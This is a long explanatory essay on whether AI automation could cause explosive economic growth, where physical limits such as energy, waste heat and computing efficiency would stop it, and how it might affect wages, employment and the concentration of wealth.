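If κ is 1, doubling the machines doubles output and pays for more research. In the simplest version of the model, that research raises technology by about 25%. Each machine then makes 25% more, so the next doubling takes 80% as long. If the first doubling took a year, all the later doublings together would take about four more years.

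*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with several research sectors that help each other. Better software speeds up chip design, for instance, and better chips speed up software research. Suppose each doubling in either field leads to 0.6 of a further doubling in the same field and 0.5 in the other. Progress in either field alone would slow, but when both fields double together, each gains 1.1 further doublings, and progress accelerates. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

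A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. The date depends on the returns to software research, which are very uncertain, but the simulation shows that the rest of the economy might need very little automation before the feedback loops start to reinforce each other.

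By contrast, Trammell and Korinek (2023), reviewing growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production dramatically raises growth even if people still do the research, while automating research alone may not. Fixed resources such as land would slow growth but not keep it low. If 5% of all income goes to the owners of these resources and technology improves by 1% a year, a fully automated economy eventually grows 20% a year. With a fixed human workforce and a third of income going to capital, growth is about 1.5% a year with the same improvement in technology.

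### The weak-link argument

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but many economists doubt that it will. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American incomes have kept growing at about 2% a year.

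Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with "weak links". Production requires many different tasks, and an unlimited supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

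Software is about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, making software infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%, and making cognitive work infinitely productive would raise it by about 19%, which they round down to 18%.

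These gains are small partly because we assumed that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work do no other work. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of the economy. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48%. If investment then raised the stock of equipment in proportion to output, the economy would end up about 2.7 times its original size, which is a large but one-time increase.

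Binder's reply to the weak-link argument relies on the same movement of workers. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Without that movement, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 3.6-fold. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but it seems reasonable to expect many workers to move over several years.

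For their long-run forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let workers move between tasks and automation speed up the discovery of new ideas. They first asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, because people improve at their tasks much more slowly than machines do.

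They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people. In May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) presented a newer simulation in which growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

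The slow forecast is uncertain, partly because it is close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the model, growth explodes if a measure of total feedback is above 1, and in the slow case it is 0.95. Growth in that case still climbs towards 19% a year, but this takes well over a century. The inputs are also uncertain. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

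The model also leaves out much of what is distinctive about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model treats all ideas as one stock, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Companies in the model also can't aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be most valuable. Coey suggests adding a supply of digital workers that grows with investment.

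The blogger Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about when capable robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor expects machines that can do general physical work around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies the 2040s or later. Both sides could use the same model, because a low elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer limits output once none of the scarce tasks need people. Jones agrees that growth would speed up once AI had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects this to take a long time.

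### Could slow adoption prevent it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings, machines and staff around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

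Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. Using a capable AI worker should be more like hiring a skilled person than redesigning a factory, and people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Profits and military competition would push companies and governments to build. Forethought's *How Fast is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers his argument that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

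Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for hospitals, banks and courts, where mistakes are costly and existing institutions have to change. It is weaker for a new company that builds robot factories from scratch, and the growth Binder describes comes from industries such as construction, machining and assembly. But these industries also need land, permits and power. A typical American power plant waits 55 months for a grid connection, and an economy that doubled every year would grow about 24-fold in that time. An explosion would therefore require places that approve construction far faster than the United States does now.

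### Has growth accelerated before?

Growth accelerated for most of history. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In a 1993 paper on the last million years, Michael Kremer explained this as a feedback loop in which better technology let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas for better technology.

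Kremer tested the theory on regions that rising seas cut off from each other around 10,000 BC. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits the theory, but the test covers only a handful of regions, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that researchers dispute how reliable the ancient population figures are.

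Von Foerster's 1960 forecast of an infinite population came from a curve that he and two colleagues fitted to past estimates. If t is the year, their equation is

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero, and the population infinity, on 13 November 2026. On that day the world had about 8.3 billion people.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
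| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The population stayed above the forecast curve until the mid-1990s, but its growth had slowed well before then. The growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980, when the curve required 2.1%. Anyone who compared only the size of the population with the forecast would have noticed the failure about 15 years late. Similarly, AI's abilities might stay on an accelerating curve for some time after their rate of improvement had begun to fall.

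The curve failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because the world ran out of food or space. Higher output therefore no longer led to a larger population. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, dates the end of the old loop between output and population to around 1880 and notes that economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. It expects AI to restore the loop because companies could use higher output to build more AI workers, whose numbers do not depend on birth rates.

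This history is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as a law of nature. It is less useful for predicting how fast a new loop would run, because the old loop took centuries per doubling for most of its existence. It also shows that people's choices can end an acceleration long before resource limits do. A society might similarly choose to spend its machines' output on comfort instead of more machines, though Binder expects competition between countries to make that difficult.

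### What do the growth figures show now?

Growth figures do not yet show an explosion. American output per hour grew faster between 2023 and 2025 than in the 2010s, but no faster than around 2000, when companies were installing computers and connecting to the internet. Income per person has stayed close to its 2% trend. Jones and Tonetti's fast case begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

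A modest effect of AI would be hard to detect in growth figures. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. If annual growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points, it would take about 18 years to distinguish even the higher figure from chance. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth also looks the same for the next 75 years whether it eventually explodes or stagnates.

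An industrial explosion would show up sooner in other figures. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work first. He also expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. Companies worldwide installed about half a million industrial robots in 2024.

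## Where would physical limits stop it?

An economy of robots and chips could keep doubling only until it ran short of energy, overheated the planet or could no longer improve its machines. The further away these limits are, the more an acceleration could change before it levelled off. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that effective compute could still grow by about 12 powers of ten through better software, about 6 through better chip technology and about 5 through making more chips on Earth.

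### The energy cost of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information costs a minimum amount of energy. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, but after a computer erases it, it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this by taking in heat. For each bit, the minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2

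where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Forethought assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Two numbers go in and one comes out, so eight bits are lost, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The minimum energy is then 2.9 × 10^−20 joules per operation. By Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can do 7 × 10^20 operations a second. It therefore uses 1.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about five million times the minimum.

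Ordinary silicon (CMOS) chips can close only a small part of this gap. If a transistor switched using only Landauer's minimum energy, random heat would constantly cause errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the energy for a reliable switch at 10 to 350 times the minimum, and assume that a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. A chip must also charge the wires that carry its signals, and the charge needed per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007.

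Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. That is roughly 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. It is about 340 times as efficient as the Rubin data centre, though that comparison counts the power for the whole site and not just the chips. If efficiency improves at Epoch AI's figure of about 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

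Some engineers think silicon is much closer to its limit. Sandia National Laboratories (2023), an American government research centre, estimated that the low-level efficiency of conventional chips could improve only about tenfold. Frank and Edwards (2025) report in *Industry perspective* that industry roadmaps project at most a doubling over the next dozen years in the efficiency of logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits.

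These figures describe single gates, while Ho and colleagues count whole operations, which designers can also improve by using fewer transistors. Ho and colleagues also allow for much smaller transistors and lower voltages than the industry plans, so their 200-fold gain is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast. However, Frank, who also worked on the Sandia estimate, is now at Vaire Computing, which is developing an alternative to conventional chips.

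As long as electricity costs money, a limit on efficiency also sets a minimum price for compute, but that price is very low. At the estimated silicon limit and $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1,800, if the chips used only 4-bit numbers and were never idle.

### Computing without erasing

Vaire's alternative is *reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of three possible inputs it received. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards and recover its inputs, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply.

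In practice, most of the saving would come from reusing electrical energy. An ordinary gate turns all the energy of its signal into heat, and *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on design software for reversible chips, puts that heat at about a million times Landauer's minimum. A reversible chip can recover part of the energy for the next operation by raising and lowering its voltages gradually. Sandia National Laboratories knows of no fundamental limit on the efficiency of computers that work this way.

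According to *RENESIS*, a reversible circuit that uses a tenth of the energy runs roughly ten times slower. Ten times as many chips could then do the same work for a tenth of the energy, but only if the work can run in parallel. Every step in a long chain of reasoning would take ten times as long. Reversible chips would therefore suit an economy with plenty of chips and little energy, but they would not shorten each cycle of the improvement loop.

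The technology is also at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in August 2025 than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation. The energy efficiency of AI hardware normally improves by about that much each year.

### How much better could software get?

Forethought estimated how much AI software could improve by comparing the computing needed to train a model with the computing a person needs to learn. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. Extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-4, Forethought assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If the model's operations are as useful as the brain's, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computing, and better software could reduce the computing needed for training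 by at least that factor.

The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and they have to share ideas through language. The brain also evolved through blind search and is made of living cells, which limited its possible designs. Forethought thinks better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 powers of ten. That would bring the total to between 9 and 15 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

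The comparison with the brain is very rough. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several powers of ten, and evolution had already done some of the learning before any person was born. The figure for GPT-6, 200 times the size of the Grok 4 training run, was also a guess. If a run the size of Grok 4's could reach human ability, the gap to the brain would be only 500-fold, and the total would fall to about 7 to 13 powers of ten.

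Even a gain of 7 powers of ten in algorithmic efficiency would be about 23 doublings, and a gain of 12 would be about 40. In the earlier worked example of a fully automated loop, progress becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings. The physical limit therefore leaves a lot of room for progress to speed up, unless improvements become much harder to find well before that limit.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ways AI self-improvement could get stuck before it reaches physical limits. For instance, the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, or the training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead.

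### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the electricity that runs computers. Cooling systems only move that heat outdoors. The Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use at 180,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts on average. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, the waste heat from this is 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse effect of human emissions adds 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat hardly matters to the global climate today. But using a hundred times as much energy, 2 × 10^15 watts, would add nearly 4 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

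At 2% a year, the average growth rate of the industrial era, energy use would take more than 230 years to rise a hundredfold. If automated factories and robots doubled every year, which *The Industrial Explosion* also considers possible, and energy use grew as fast, the same rise would take under seven years.

The table applies Balbi and Lingam's equation for the balance between incoming and outgoing heat.

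| Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Warming | Time with yearly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 4 watts | 1.2 °C | 6.6 years |
| 500 times | 20 watts | 6 °C | 9 years |
| 4,300 times | 170 watts | 42 °C | 12 years |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At around 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water to space. The equation leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the real warming would be greater. With feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C.

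This limit applies to energy use, so an economy could still increase its output by using energy more efficiently. But a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow only 3.3 more doublings of output.

### Sunlight on Earth and in space

Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth turns into heat anyway. A solar panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space. The Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight, so in Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, each watt of solar power adds 0.3 watts of heat. If energy use doubled every year, using solar power would delay the same warming by less than two years.

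Real panels add more heat than ideal ones. A black panel that turns a quarter of the light into electricity, on ground that would have reflected 30% of it, adds 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On darker ground, it would add less. A nuclear plant still releases more, about three watts of heat in all for each watt of electricity.

Sunlight is also limited. Perfect panels over the whole planet, oceans included, would collect about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 8,500 times today's energy use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about 13 years. Forethought's estimate that chip production could grow by 5 powers of ten combines a 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity with a 3,000-fold rise in energy from sunlight on Earth. If that means 3,000 times today's total energy use, it would require more than a third of all the sunlight and add about 36 watts of heat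 per square metre, even with ideal panels. Keeping energy use to a hundred times today's would lower the estimate by about one and a half powers of ten.

Solar panels limit the speed of growth too. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that an economy powered by panels can't grow faster than the panels generate the energy it took to make them. If that takes a year, an economy that doubles its panels every year has to use about 70% of their output to make more panels.

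These limits explain why some writers look to space, even though orbital data centres may not be practical for years. Machines there could radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. They could also draw on far more sunlight, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of what the Sun emits. Forethought estimates that capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9 powers of ten. The factories and computers would have to be in space too, because energy collected there and sent down would still end up as heat on Earth.

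If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would reach the Sun's entire output in 44 years. Further growth would require energy from other stars. Since nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which in the long run is much slower than any exponential.

### From a singularity to an S-curve

Forethought adds up its estimates to find how far each kind of intelligence explosion could go. The effective compute of the largest training runs now grows about 15-fold a year, so the remaining growth can also be expressed as years of progress at today's pace.

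| What AI improves | Room left in effective compute | Years of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 times | 10 |
| Software and chip technology | 10^18 times | 15 |
| Both, plus chip production on Earth | 10^23 times | 20 |
| All three, using all the Sun's energy | 10^32 times | 27 |

On these figures, today's pace of progress could not continue past the middle of the century, even without an intelligence explosion. The figures also suggest that a software intelligence explosion would bring forward at most about a decade of progress, though that progress might happen within a year or two.

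Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest equation for one,

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is a hundredth of K, the growth rate is only 1% lower than at the start. If the ceiling is 10^12 times the starting level, A has by then risen ten-billionfold, and any noticeable slowdown comes in the last few doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a similar term to equations for super-exponential growth, so that this growth also levels off. A minimum generation time would probably stop the growth rate from rising well before growth levels off.

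Real progress may slow earlier and more gradually than in this equation, since ideas can get harder to find from the start. But an intelligence explosion could happen even if the ceiling is much lower than Forethought thinks. If software could improve only a thousandfold, that would still equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a fast enough loop could produce it in months.

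## What would happen to human work and income?

Compute could become far cheaper before it reached any physical limit, and its price determines what an employer would have to pay for AI to do a worker's job. While compute is scarce, people may earn good wages even for work that AI does better. If compute became very cheap, people couldn't earn much for such work, and their incomes would depend more on what else was scarce and on who owned the machines.

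### Why people might keep well-paid work

People could have plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything, as Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). The argument relies on *comparative advantage*, an idea economists first used to explain trade between countries. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from more valuable deals.

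Smith gives an example in which a certain amount of compute can provide either an AI doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. While compute is scarce, its owner uses it for engineering and the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI appointment would be worth five times as much.

This works only while there is enough $2,000 engineering work to use up the compute. As companies build more compute, they move on to less valuable work and the price of compute falls. Once the compute for an AI appointment costs less than $1,000, AI appointments are worth selling too. If five appointments with the human doctor are as good as one with the AI, she can charge at most a fifth of what the compute costs. That is $100 if the compute costs $500, and $2 if it costs $10, which is too little to live on even though she still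 has a comparative advantage in medicine.

Smith replies that no amount of compute is enough to cause this, because a richer society would also want more AI and bid up its price. But the price doesn't rise if supply grows faster than demand, and the price of AI computing power has fallen since 2023 even though spending on chips has risen sharply.

In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that good jobs are only a possibility and depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people. That limit might be the rising cost of chip factories or laws restricting data centres. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects more generally that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail once AI is strong enough.

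### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to pay in the long run if AI can do any job given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. An employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, so

highest hourly wage = compute needed for an hour's work × price of compute

If that compute costs $2, the wage can't go above $2. If compute becomes a hundred times cheaper, the ceiling falls to 2 cents.

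Goods would become cheaper too, because machines would make them. But the price of something falls a hundredfold only if its entire cost falls with the price of compute. The table shows how long a person earning 2 cents an hour would have to work to buy something that used to cost $2, then an hour's pay.

| Part of the cost that falls with compute | New price | Hours of work to buy it |
|---|---|---|
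| All | 2 cents | 1 |
| 90% | 22 cents | 11 |
| Half | $1.01 | about 50 |
| None | $2 | 100 |

Software would be near the top of this table, and the rent on land in a crowded city near the bottom.

Restrepo's main model corresponds to the first row, since compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Eventually AI can do all the essential work, and each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output. The price of compute, measured in goods, then settles above zero. The wage ceiling, also measured in goods, therefore stops falling, but it doesn't rise as the economy grows.

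More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling on pay either. If every task takes half as much compute, a worker saves the employer half as much compute, but each unit of compute can make twice as many goods, so the ceiling stays the same when measured in goods. A person's pay buys less only if AI improves faster at that person's job than at making what they buy. Programmers are at particular risk, because AI is improving fastest at work that a program can check.

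Restrepo explains why people and AI would not each specialise when compute keeps growing, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that they should. If only people produced energy, for example, a shortage of energy would hold back the rest of the economy, and it would soon be worth using compute to produce more. People might keep work that is less essential, such as hospitality or crafts, but only because there would be enough of them to do it for less than the compute would cost.

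Restrepo still concludes that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy without AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce goods in the old way and earn their old wages. But Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. *Discussion* cites evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

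In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero even if wages don't fall. That share can't exceed the fraction of all useful computation, by brains and chips together, that human brains do. If chips did 99 times as much useful computation as all human brains combined, wages would make up at most 1% of income.

How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits AI. If the limit is compute, companies automate gradually as they get more of it, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for a better algorithm, pay can drop to the ceiling as soon as the algorithm arrives.

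Thompson and colleagues expect some work to be automated sooner than other work, because some tasks need far more compute than others. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Work with text could change much sooner, because the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance is falling by much more than half each year.

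### When wages rise and when they fall

Human labour was not always valuable. *The Economics of Transformative AI* explains that before industrialisation, land was the scarce resource. Machines then made labour the scarce resource instead, wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation could continue this rise or reverse it. In their model, production requires many tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. This makes the economy more productive but crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Building more machines raises wages, because it makes people scarcer relative to machines. But if automation gets too far ahead of investment, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do. People have to do some of those tasks, and everyone's wage falls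 to what a machine would earn.

If some tasks always need people, long-run wage growth depends on the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The table applies the model's formulas to Korinek and Suh's illustrative figures.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 18% or more | none, after a collapse |

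The first row resembles the past century. Speeding up automation from there would raise wages faster, but only up to a point.

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before machines take over the last task. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With the figures Korinek and Suh use, wages fall to about 36% of their starting level.

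That 36% is very uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that existing data can't show how productive people would be in a fully automated economy, so the same data could fit a higher or lower final wage.

Wages can also recover. In one simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start rising again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. If machines also do research, better technology can raise wages even for people who compete directly with them, although labour's share of income keeps falling.

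Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investors have provided enough equipment for the larger workforce. If immigrants have a different mix of skills, existing workers gain as a group, though those with skills similar to the immigrants' may lose.

Unlike immigration, better robots can draw investment away from the tools people use. Suppose a third of the income from work done by people goes to the owners of the equipment they use, and robots become 10% more efficient each year. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, wages then rise only if the technology people work with improves by more than 5% a year.

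### Competition for land and energy

Wages are at greater risk if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the scenario that resembles the past century and give it 10% of income. Wages in that scenario would otherwise grow forever, but with the added resource they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

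According to Trammell and Korinek, if all technological progress goes into machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one divided by natural resources' share of income. That share is now less than 5%. At 5%, the limit is 20, so wages would fall only if machines were nearly perfect replacements for people. If the share were 25%, the limit would be 4.

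Smith thinks the main economic danger from AI is competition for energy and land. Horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but the land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other purposes. Similarly, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith expects most governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting the resources AI can use.

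Expensive land would still benefit people who own some. Restrepo notes that combined income from wages and land would rise even if wages did not. But a tenant who lives on wages would earn less and pay more rent.

### Work that people want people to do

Cheap compute does not cap pay for work that customers specifically want a person to do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what people pay to see. Trammell and Korinek report similar suggestions about childcare, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They also note that spending on horses and sailing boats has never approached zero, even though engines replaced them for most purposes.

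Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything. But society might stop reserving them, since it would be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

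Total pay for such work depends on how much people choose to spend on it. Wages now make up about 60% of American income. If the economy grew tenfold and people spent 10% of their income on human work, workers would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today, or about two-thirds more than they earn now. If people spent only 1%, workers would earn about a sixth of what they earn now.

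### The labour market in 2026

AI has not yet had a large effect on the labour market as a whole. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, September 2026) describes AI's effects in economic data so far as "relatively muted", although people are using AI much more. The evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI is mixed.

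The calm so far could mean that the effects will stay small or that they have only begun. Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios up to 2030, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. We therefore can't yet tell much about which scenario is right.

In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34% higher. Electricians and construction workers benefit partly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

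The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI. Their median answers imply a result between these two scenarios, with output 8% higher and cognitive employment 4% lower by 2030.

In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total wages therefore barely change, while income from capital rises by about 80%. As a group, workers who own no capital would get almost none of the gain, though some would do very well.

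### Who would own the machines?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation would probably make inequality keep growing. The paper starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When rich people bought more machines, they needed more workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on each machine fell. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them. But if robots can use the hammers, returns no longer fall for this reason, and small differences in returns can compound. If two families start with equal wealth and one earns 25% a year on it while the other earns 20%, the first will be almost eight times as rich after 50 years.

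Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

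The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house is unlikely to gain much value from automation, because it plays no part in making computers or robots. Many of the companies likely to gain most are private, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them. Private companies now account for 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

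Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, these countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, because a large supply of cheap labour would no longer give them much reason to expect investment.

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share would fall to zero only in an extreme case. For capital to keep growing without limit, its return must keep covering the return savers require and the value machines lose through wear and obsolescence. A shortage of land could lower capital's return, and rapid AI progress makes existing machines lose value faster. At the recent pace of improvement in AI chips, a chip loses about a third of its value each year. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%.

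These are good reasons to doubt that labour's share of income would reach zero. But if capital's share rose from 40% to 70%, labour's share would still halve, from 60% to 30%, and owning capital would matter much more than it does now.

Albrecht's stronger point is that while production still needs people, a tax on capital discourages investment, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. Trammell and Patel's main remedy could therefore hurt the people it is meant to help if governments adopted it too early.

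### Ways to share the gains

Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality after full automation, though they acknowledge it would slow growth. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, because they expect this to discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. They also suggest giving small investors better access to fast-growing companies and requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth.

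A country acting alone would find it hard to tax capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. The lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but after only a year if it earns 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore call for international coordination. They expect this to become harder, because a country that attracts enough capital could soon outgrow all the countries trying to pressure it.

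Restrepo mentions two other approaches. Governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the income from it.

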